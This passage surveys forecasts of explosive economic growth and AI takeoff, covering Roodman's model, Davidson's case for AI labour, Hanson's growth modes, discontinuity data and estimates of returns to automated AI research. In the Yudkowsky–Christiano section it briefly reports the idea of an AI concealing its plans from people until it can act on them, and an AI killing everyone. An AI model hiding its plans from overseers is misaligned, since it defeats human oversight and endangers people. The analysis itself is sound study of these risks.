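Roodman offers the projection of infinite output in 2047 as a challenge to conventional forecasts that look only at recent decades, and he doesn't expect it to come true. To interpret it, he turned to a model in which some of the economy's output goes to each of several inputs (people, capital, skills and technology).

In a simple example from Roodman, such an economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double every input. Doubling the people, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input gains four units and rises from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

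An economy in this kind of model almost always either explodes or decays. Roodman ran two simulations that differed only in their starting levels of technology, capital and skill, which were 0.03117 units in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy barely changed for a long time and then exploded around the year 1800, while the second decayed and never recovered. In another simulation, where economic activity used up natural resources, growth still exploded, but this exhausted the resources and output crashed to zero.

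He therefore reads the infinities as a sign of instability. An economy whose growth rate rises with its size tends to diverge from any steady path. It could diverge upwards, most plausibly because of AI, or downwards. He lists several factors missing from the equation that would keep output finite, including the time innovations take to spread, the limited flow of energy from the sun, and people's ability to change course when they see trouble coming.

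This is a sensible interpretation, but it gives up most of the precision of the original result. If the equation shows only that the world economy is unstable, neither the year 2047 nor the figure of 10^−69 has special significance. The result is still a reason to put more probability on growth far above or far below 2% or 3%.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's third step, in which output feeds more people, no longer holds. In developed countries, birth rates began to fall around 1880 even though incomes were rising, a change called the demographic transition. One leading explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Since then, according to Davidson, more output has made people richer instead of increasing the population.

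Growth accelerates when f, the share of inputs that output can't increase, is below r. While population responded to output, f covered little more than land, or about a tenth of inputs. Once population stopped responding, f also included labour, which receives roughly two-thirds of income in a modern economy. An r of 0.3 is well above a tenth but well below two-thirds, so growth no longer accelerates, even though capital and technology still respond to output.

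Davidson argues that this theory explains both why growth accelerated until about 1900 and why growth in income per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant since then, as the number of researchers kept rising while ideas became harder to find. He gives about a 75% probability that population growth is the ultimate explanation for the recent steady growth. The theory also explains why Roodman's equation, which implicitly assumes that population still responds to output, overshoots after 1960.

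Davidson concluded that growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century because birth rates fell, rather than because ideas became much harder to find. In the growth models he examined, acceleration would have continued despite the steep decline in research productivity if population had kept responding to output. With falling birth rates, it would have ended even if research productivity had declined much more gently.

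The condition above supports him for any r between land's share and about two-thirds. But Roodman's fit to the whole record implies an r slightly above one, though this estimate is rough. If r had stayed that high, growth could have kept accelerating without a contribution from population. So the demographic explanation probably also requires that ideas have become harder to find, at least compared with the distant past.

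### Labour that output can buy

Whatever the exact mix of causes, people stopped being an input that the economy could expand by growing. Davidson's argument is that AI could become one. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Growth accelerates when output can buy more of nearly all the inputs that produce it.
2. Before about 1880 those inputs included labour, and growth accelerated. Afterwards they didn't, and it stopped accelerating.
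3. AI systems that could do what human workers do would be a form of labour that output can buy.
4. With such systems, growth would accelerate again and could pass 30% a year before anything stopped it.
5. People could develop such systems early enough for this to happen by 2100.

The first two premises are the account of history above. Davidson illustrates the third with an imaginary announcement that Google has built robots able to do any human job for less than a person costs. Companies could then use their profits to buy more robot workers as easily as they buy other machines. The old feedback loop ran from ideas to output to people and back to ideas, and AI systems would take the place of people in the new one.

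The argument doesn't depend on ancient history, because standard models of modern growth give the same result. Suppose that AI systems do all the work, so that output depends only on technology and on the stock of machines, K, which now includes the AI workers:

Y = A·K

growth rate of K = (share of output invested)·A − w

The constant w is again the rate at which things wear out. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents of output a year, people reinvest a quarter of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by about 3% a year. If technology improves until the same machines produce $1.40 a year, the stock grows by 30% a year. Any lasting improvement in A raises the growth rate, however hard ideas are to find. Today's economy doesn't grow this way because extra machines eventually have nobody to operate them.

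Complete automation is a demanding assumption, but many models require only that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceed one, which means that enough capital can replace any worker, even if very inefficiently. Davidson's rough threshold is a "virtual worker", AI that could do anything a highly skilled person could do remotely. He expects such AI to lead soon to the necessary robots. There is a large, separate dispute about whether a few tasks that machines can't do would hold back everything else.

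He puts the probability of the fourth premise, that AI able to replace workers would lead to explosive growth, at more than one in three. He is deeply uncertain about what might get in the way, from regulation to the time that physical experiments take, but thinks it less than 50% likely that such a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth. The Chinese economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, though it was catching up with richer countries, and individual firms often grow by 30% a year. The rewards for removing obstacles would be enormous, and one country removing them might be enough.

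For the fifth, he puts the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives by 2080 at more than 30%. That deadline leaves two decades for the AI workforce to build up. In 2021, he weighed three forecasts for that date. A survey of AI researchers alone would have led him to about 45%, and his own estimate from historical analogies was about 15%. He gave most of the weight to his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate of about 70%, which was based on when the necessary computing power would become affordable. The weighted average is about 58%, so the 30% in the main argument is a cautious lower bound.

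He multiplies the two lower bounds to reach his main conclusion, that the probability of explosive growth this century is more than 10%. His best guess is about 30%, though he says it might be anywhere from 15% to 60% on a different day. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to take explosive growth seriously than to accept any particular probability.

### Infinite output and other objections

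The economist Robert Solow joked about the difference between predicting that a quantity will eventually pass any limit and predicting that it will do so "before Christmas". Critics conclude that a theory that predicts infinite output can't be trusted about anything. Davidson replies, as Ord does, that a theory can be useful over a limited range. He adds that this loop will stop once people are using the available physical resources as well as they can be used. Such a limit must exist, but that doesn't show that the economy is near it now.

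He also points out that some models of explosive growth never produce an infinity. In the equation Y = A·K, for example, if technology improves by a constant percentage each year, output grows doubly exponentially: its growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite on every date. Someone who rejects infinities on principle can therefore still expect growth to pass 30%, which seems to answer the objection completely.

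Another objection is that 30% growth is too far outside experience. Davidson answers that the same reasoning would have failed before. In Roodman's data, world growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. An economist in 1750 who ruled out anything far above the historical range would have ruled out the growth of the twentieth century. This is a good reason not to treat 30% growth as impossible, but it is weaker evidence that such growth will happen, because it rests on two earlier tenfold increases, one of them known only from very uncertain figures.

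Davidson has a harder time explaining away expert opinion. In the most thorough survey he found, every economist was at least 90% confident that average growth in income per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100, and their average forecast was 2.1%. The survey showed them data only from 1900 onwards and didn't mention advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10. These are fair reasons to discount the result, but they don't show that the economists would have given different forecasts if asked differently.

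Without AI that can replace workers, Davidson mostly expects economic growth to slow as population growth slows. His best guesses for growth in world income per person this century reflect this. He gives a probability of about 40% to growth below 1.5% a year, 30% to explosive growth and 8% to growth between 5% and 30%. He gives about 25% to growth near its recent rate, which most of the published projections he examined assume.

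## The case that growth changes in jumps

In Davidson's account, growth speeds up a little whenever the economy gets larger. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides the same history into a few long exponential eras, each with growth a hundred or more times faster than the one before. A century of steady growth counts against a theory in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, but Hanson would expect it between jumps, so in his account it is no reason to think the next jump is far away.

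### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson's paper, which he revised until the end of 2000, uses 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BCE. Most came from the economic historian Brad DeLong. For dates before 10,000 BCE, Hanson substituted newer population estimates of about ten thousand people in two million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE.

He first treated output as the sum of several parts, each growing exponentially at its own rate. A part that starts out tiny but grows quickly has no visible effect on the total for a long time. Eventually it overtakes the others, and from then on the whole economy grows at its rate. Four such parts fit the data well, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious period of history. It seems to be there only because simple addition makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. Hanson therefore prefers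 to combine an old part x and a new part y like this:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the takeover more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. With this formula he needs only three parts, which he calls growth modes, and the fit is slightly better. (Both versions also fit more closely than a hyperbola, which has fewer parameters to adjust.)

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of output | Speed-up over the previous mode | Increase in output due to the mode |
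|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246-fold | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold | over 590-fold so far |

The estimate of a is 2.4 for the change to farming, which makes that change abrupt. Hanson finds this plausible because farmers and foragers competed for the same land. The estimate is only 0.094 for the change to industry, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories while factories supplied better tools to farms. Industry takes over so slowly that it provides half of output only around 2020, and growth should keep rising towards 11.6% a year even if no new mode appears.

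Hanson's simplest explanation for why the economy didn't grow this fast earlier is that a new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. If so, the new activity should exist on a small scale before it affects total output. Hanson suggests that organised science played this role for the industrial mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double.

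### Where the two-week doubling time comes from

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will differ from industry by about as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors. He divides industry's doubling time by each past speed-up:

6.3 years / 144 = 2.3 weeks

6.3 years / 246 = 1.3 weeks

He gets a third figure from animal evolution. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the foraging economy doubled about 152 times as fast. Another speed-up of that size would give a new doubling time of 2.1 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year.

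He estimates the date similarly, by counting how many times output doubled under each mode. Foraging produced 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6. Industry had already produced more than 9.2 by 2000, so on this count the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If he counts only the doublings while a mode is dominant, the dates become 2067 and 2075. The brain series gives 2072 on the first count and 2120 on the second.

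Even a jump of this size would take time. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by a barely noticeable 6% in 2041, for example from 5% to 5.3% a year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BCE and 2040.

Hanson's estimates of the doubling time have varied considerably. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post from June 1998 (Hanson, 1998), gave a range of one month to four years. The abstract of the final version (Hanson, 2000) gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years", but says the evidence only weakly suggests this. In 2008, he named machine intelligence as a suitable cause in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Econlib (2008) quotes a passage from that article predicting growth 60 to 250 times as fast, with a doubling time between a week and a month. But the passage starts from an economy that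 doubles every 15 years, and dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The range of a week to a month follows only from the six-year doubling time in the table.

### How much two transitions can support

Only two of the three similar figures (1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks) come from economic history. If speed-ups, counted in doublings, follow a normal distribution, the two economic ones, 7.9 and 7.2 doublings, give a 95% range for the next one of roughly zero to 15. The next mode could then be anywhere from no faster than industry to nearly 40,000 times as fast. Including brain growth narrows the range to a speed-up of between 48-fold and 650-fold, so most of the precision comes from a series that doesn't measure output.

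The result also depends on what counts as a mode. In the version that adds four parts together, the change to industry splits into speed-ups of 15-fold and 4-fold. Hanson then gets possible doubling times from under three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, which would be very fast but below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

The method can be tested on the last transition. Someone who applied it in 1700 would have known of only one economic speed-up, which was 246-fold, and would have predicted a new doubling time of 909/246, or 3.7 years. The actual doubling time was 6.3 years by the three-mode estimate and 15 by the four-part one, so the forecast would have been a little too fast but far better than extending the farming trend. The predicted date would have been less accurate, because assuming that farming would last as many doublings as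 foraging would have put the arrival of industry more than a thousand years too late.

Hanson ran a different test by fitting his models to data up to 1900. The four-part version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold, because in that version industry did not take over until 2060. Both forecasts concern a growth mode that was already under way, so they are weak evidence of his ability to predict a new one.

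Growth since he wrote has been slower than the preferred version predicts. When two modes contribute equally, the formula makes total growth the average of their rates, which is about 5.5% a year around 2020. Actual growth has been about 3%. The two-week doubling time therefore deserves little confidence, which seems to leave the fairly modest conclusion that growth has changed enormously at least twice and could do so again.

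### Jumps in individual technologies

World output has gone through very few transitions, but there are many technologies to study for evidence of jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs. The researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. They then chose measures of progress for which they could find historical data.

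AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the invention arrived 95 years earlier than the trend implied. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years, and robust if the new figure lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Robustness is a matter of judgement.

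The team found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were large. Many of these came from patchy records, and only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, since one event can affect several trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile.

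Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight doubled twice, from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. In 1945 it jumped to about 4,500 times that of TNT, another 11 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts estimates that the jump was equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace points to several possible reasons, including a newly discovered source of energy, enormous spending, and a chain reaction that doesn't work below a critical mass. The cost of a given amount of explosive power didn't clearly fall, however.

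Penicillin didn't cause a jump in any syphilis trend the team measured, though many people would expect it to have done so. US deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. Doctors already had a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet", and among patients who took one or the other, penicillin was hardly more effective. Its advantage was that it was far less unpleasant to take.

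Some jumps result from steady progress in something that the trend leaves out. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919 because early aeroplanes couldn't fly 1,600 miles without stopping. But aeroplanes' speed and range improved year by year, and when they could make the crossing, they did it about four times as fast as the fastest liner. A forecaster could have seen this jump coming by tracking the progress of aeroplanes, but not by tracking only Atlantic crossings.

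The size of a jump also depends on which curve the forecaster expected. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But warship size had been growing more like a hyperbola that would become vertical in the late 1860s, and compared with that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship size did not keep following the hyperbola, and by Grace's account it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

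### What base rate the jumps give

About 32% of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound because the team went looking for jumps, and a fair sample of technologies would presumably contain fewer. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 technologies out of 50 with a "big" jump and guesses that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%.

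Neither percentage is a forecast for a particular period. AI Impacts also gives an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 2% chance of one over twenty years. But it finds that 1.4% of new data points are such jumps, so a trend that sets twenty new records would have about a 25% chance of containing one. AI developers can set twenty records on a popular test in a few years, so the choice between these two rates matters far more than any correction for selection.

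Measuring jumps in years of past progress also makes them almost impossible in a fast-moving field. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump means 17 extra doublings, or an increase of more than 100,000-fold. A sudden hundredfold increase would be alarming, but it would count as less than four years of progress. AI Impacts found that neither AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, nor any chess program from 1984 to 2018 made a ten-year jump, but the ten-year threshold makes this weaker evidence of smooth progress than it seems. The image-recognition trend also had only two years of earlier data.

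The investigation gives some support to Hanson's picture. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a jump is often the start of faster growth, and a forecaster who sees one shouldn't expect the old rate to return.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on AI

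Hanson argued for gradual change in a 2008 debate about AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson thought that an AI revolution would consist of many inventions building on one another over decades or more. An economy can jump to a new growth rate this way without any single invention being decisive. Yudkowsky expects a much more sudden change, in which one project builds a system that breaks every earlier trend.

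Yudkowsky later debated Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects very fast but continuous acceleration. In 2021, Yudkowsky replied section by section to Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", and the two then discussed it (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano first argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with almost as large an effect. He expects people to foresee the profits and invest heavily. If a company could raise money for an AI able to take over the world, he argues, it would have been worth raising half as much six months earlier for one that could only transform it.

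Yudkowsky accepts that transformative AI will have earlier versions, but denies that their effects will be proportionate. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have built nothing close to a spaceship. In a nuclear reactor, if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 further neutrons, a thousand neutrons will almost completely die out after 10,000 rounds, while at 1.001 they will become about 22 million. He thinks AI able to improve itself could cross a similar threshold. Incentives can also change suddenly, because an AI that could hide only 95% of its plans would wait, while one that could hide all of them might act on them.

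Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology. Qualities that nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly, whereas AI developers work directly on usefulness. Yudkowsky replies that this explains the example away without showing that AI will be different. Humans are still proof that a fairly small change to a brain can produce much more general abilities, so developers might come across a similar change.

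AI Impacts' data slightly favor Christiano. The 16 trends for single features of products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 had 0.7. Single features are often not what buyers mainly care about, so he would predict roughly this smoother progress in the other trends. Nuclear weapons remain a good example for Yudkowsky, since governments worked directly on their power and still got a jump equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. The disagreement then depends on whether general intelligence has a threshold like critical mass, which can't be settled from the history of technology.

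### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano calls it a "slow takeoff" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. He expects a slow takeoff, which would still mean faster growth than China managed during its long boom.

Any hyperbola with a scale exponent B of 2 or less passes Christiano's test, because it completes a four-year doubling by the time its first one-year doubling begins. With B at 0.55, the last four-year doubling ends 8.6 years before output would become infinite, and the first one-year doubling begins about 3.2 years before. Estimates of B from the historical record are well below 2, so Christiano is predicting roughly the kind of acceleration that Roodman found in the past. Hanson's illustrated jump would fail the test. When his formula is applied to a new mode that doubles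 every 2.3 weeks, output grows by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling.

Economic growth may have jumped in a similar way before. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Impacts searched estimates of past output for doublings not preceded by a much slower one. One seems to have occurred around 9000 BCE, when farming began, though the records are sparse.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that output could also fail the test even if AI progressed smoothly. If AI started with a tiny share of output and quadrupled its production every year while the rest of the economy grew by 3% a year, total output would rise by only about 67% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. If AI production tripled each year instead, output would pass. The test therefore measures how quickly AI takes over the economy as well as whether its abilities grow continuously.

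### What the two views implied for 2023 to 2026

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky expects steady growth to continue indefinitely. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano bases his forecast on the doubling time of world output, which fell from 1,000 years in the first millennium to 15 years by 1975. It has since risen to 20 years or more, but he expects AI to make growth accelerate again. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay on trend, at about 5% a year, until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He thinks regulation and slow institutions will hold back what AI could add to output before then.

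The two views therefore gave nearly the same forecast for world output between 2023 and 2026. Christiano's test sets an order of events but no date, so his view didn't require a four-year doubling to begin by 2026. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth up to the end. Output has grown by far less than the 19% a year that a four-year doubling requires, which is consistent with both views.

They differed more about AI itself. Christiano's view implied heavy investment, increasingly useful products and abilities that improved along predictable curves. Yudkowsky's view left more room for sudden leaps, and he thought many abilities had seemed to "click" at once between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The time horizon that METR measures has grown along a fairly regular curve, even though its doubling time has shortened. This fits Christiano's view only somewhat better, because Yudkowsky had allowed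 for smooth progress below the threshold he fears.

Christiano's view would be in more serious trouble if AI systems became able to do most human work while output still grew at 3% a year. He expects weaker systems to have transformed the economy before then, whereas Yudkowsky expects approval processes to hold those systems up.

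## The case that automated AI research would feed on itself

In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for runaway AI progress. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*).

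Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. He gives a reason to think each machine could build a better one, but he doesn't say how much better it would be or how long the work would take. If each new design took twice as long as the last, the machines would keep improving but progress would slow down. The outcome depends on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above or below one. Neutron multiplication in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor has the same threshold.

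The term "intelligence explosion" has more than one meaning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that AI can keep speeding up without more people or computing power. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. Self-sustaining acceleration could still be too slow to meet this looser definition, so a forecast needs to cover both whether the acceleration would sustain itself and how fast progress would be.

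### The loop when AI does all the research

A software intelligence explosion would come from better software alone, running on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Software here includes the data, algorithms and code behind AI systems, and the way companies organise their research. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved AI system to develop its successor almost immediately, while better chips require years of construction and manufacturing.

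The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test of research skills, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction, as Chan and colleagues allow. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers today. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current systems do.

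Jones's idea production function shows how this workforce would affect the pace of progress. Here, A is the quality of AI software, measured by how efficiently it uses chips. Research effort, L, is the number of AI researchers the chips can run, which rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next percentage gain is 2^β times as hard. The growth rate therefore changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), and rises only if λ is greater than β, meaning r is above one.

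An example shows more intuitively why the threshold is one. When people do the research, technology's growth rate settles at r times the growth rate of research effort. Suppose r is 1.4 and effort grows by 10% a year, so technology grows by 14%. If AI does the research, better technology means more research effort, so effort now grows by 14% too. Technology can then grow by nearly 20%, and growth keeps accelerating. If r is 0.7, growth instead falls from 10% to 7% and then to 4.9%, so software would keep improving, but ever more slowly.

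The assumption that L rises in proportion to A is easiest to defend for improvements that make AI systems cheaper to run. Other improvements make training more efficient, so a company can train a more capable system with the same chips, which gives it better researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion here too, but call this assumption "potentially questionable".

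### A tenfold pace in about a year and a half

For their own illustration, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research. This gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and the scale exponent B, which equals λ − β, is 0.39. They assume that better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. That is a growth rate of 15.4% a month, compounded continuously, and the usual formula for a hyperbola gives the time left before the curve turns vertical:

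1 / (0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 17 months

On a hyperbola, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve goes to infinity. Progress is therefore ten times as fast as today when a tenth of that time remains, after about 15 months.

| Months after full automation | Pace compared with today | Software efficiency, accelerating | Software efficiency at today's steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|
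| 5 | 1.4 times | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.5 times | 10 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 3.6 times | 26 | 6.3 |
| 14 | 6.3 times | 110 | 8.6 |
| 15 | 10 times | 380 | 10 |
| 16 | 26 times | 4,100 | 12 |

Chan and colleagues report that the tenfold pace arrives within about 1.5 years, a figure they get by adding up whole doublings instead of solving the equation. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and the pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and count the first as a full 4.5 months, for a total of about 17 months. On the exact curve the first doubling takes only 3.9 months, because growth speeds up during it. The exact curve also happens to turn vertical at 17 months, whereas by their method the infinite series of doublings would take 19 months.

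The λ of 1.40 is harder to accept. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most one, as Tadepalli does, to allow for duplicated work. Chan and colleagues give no reason in their supplement for a higher value. A value above one also conflicts with their main text, which lists duplicated effort among the things that could hold an explosion back. A likely explanation is that the data only weakly constrain λ by itself. One average rate of progress per field can narrow down the ratio of λ to β, but many pairs of values have the same ratio.

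The choice matters because r determines whether progress accelerates, while λ − β determines how quickly. The next table changes one input at a time. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. The table therefore also includes the implied efficiency doubling time of 7.6 months.

| Inputs | Months until a tenfold pace |
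|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' values | 15 |
| r = 1.9 | 9 |
| r = 1.2 | 25 |
| Same r, but λ = 1 | 21 |
| Same r, but λ = 0.6 | 35 |
| Efficiency doubles every 7.6 months | 25 |
| r below 1 | never |

The threshold at r = 1 is also less dramatic than a reactor's critical threshold. If r were 1.05 and λ were 0.6, progress would accelerate, but its pace would take 17 years to rise tenfold. A company could cross the threshold without anyone noticing a sudden change.

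Chan and colleagues might also be too cautious in starting their calculation from today's pace of progress, since millions of AI researchers would presumably speed up research as soon as they began work. They add that the result holds only if r stays at its estimated level and nothing else gets in the way, and that r must eventually fall below one as software approaches physical limits.

### How researchers estimate r

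If software quality doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, r is 1.4. To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown, and neither is easy to measure.

The best data come from computer chess. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, summarises the estimates in *Estimating Idea Production*. Volunteers who work on the chess program Stockfish propose changes and test them in games against the existing version. The number of tests is a reasonable measure of research effort. To measure output, the researchers calculate how much extra computing time would have produced the same gain in playing strength as each improvement.

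This gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value has about a one in eight chance of being above one. Stockfish is a chess engine, though, and its development may be a poor guide to research at an AI company.

Epoch AI also reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimate of r is above one in all four. But the researchers base each estimate on their starting assumptions about r and a single data point, the average rate of improvement over several years. They therefore give more weight to the chess result, and conclude that the data are not strong evidence that software alone could produce hyperbolic growth.

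Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by the number of people publishing in a field. Ho and Whitfill's central values for r are between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Language models have the highest central value, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so progress in either could slow down after automation.

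Counting authors is a crude measure of effort. A count limited to language models misses the work behind ideas borrowed from other fields, such as "residual connections" from computer vision. A broader count would include many people whose work had nothing to do with language models. If the number of missing researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, the true r is higher than the estimate, and if it grew faster, the true r is lower.

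Ho and Whitfill therefore measured research input differently, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, combined research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Over a similar period, training efficiency for language models improved about threefold a year. On these figures, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI could use for free. Academic effort probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r.

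The output measures have problems too. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software improvement, so they had to assume the rate was constant. Progress may have sped up after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The estimates also use training efficiency, though the size of an automated workforce depends mainly on how efficiently AI systems run.

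Chan and colleagues point out a bias that probably makes the estimates too high. AI companies were rapidly buying more chips throughout the period, and some improvements only pay off at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a company has a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when it doesn't. Some of what looks like the work of more researchers may therefore be an effect of more chips, which would not keep coming in a software-only explosion. (Ho and Whitfill warn that a shortage of computing power for experiments could by itself push all of their estimates below one.)

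Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also count a more capable system as just a larger number of ordinary researchers.

Jones's formula may also not apply to such a workforce at all, because economists developed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the assumption that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Some work has to happen in sequence, so a billion researchers may get little more done in a day than a million. Even so, the article says that automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

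Despite these problems, the estimate of r for software, roughly one, is much higher than Bloom and colleagues' 0.3 for the US economy. This gap is a good reason not to expect AI research to slow down simply because ideas elsewhere have become much harder to find, but it isn't enough to show that r is above one.

### How Forethought arrives at 1.2

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that r was probably high enough for AI progress to accelerate once AI did all the research. Davidson, who also wrote the 2021 study of explosive growth, extended this analysis with Thomas Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 for r from computer vision and adjust it for factors missing from the data.

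| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The step from 1.4 to 2.8 depends on how useful a more capable researcher is. Davidson and Houlden suppose that an AI company uses a doubling of training efficiency to train a better system, and they ask how many doublings of the workforce would be as useful as that better system. They settle on 2, which lies between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

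Davidson and Houlden lower r from 3 to 1.7 because two measurements of progress in computer vision differ. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI measured only the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance, which halved every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden prefer the slower rate because it leaves out algorithms that researchers could discover only with larger computers, so they multiply r by 9/16.

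For the last step, they assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, which they estimate is about ten orders of magnitude away. Software would cover three of those by 2030, so r would have fallen by 30%.

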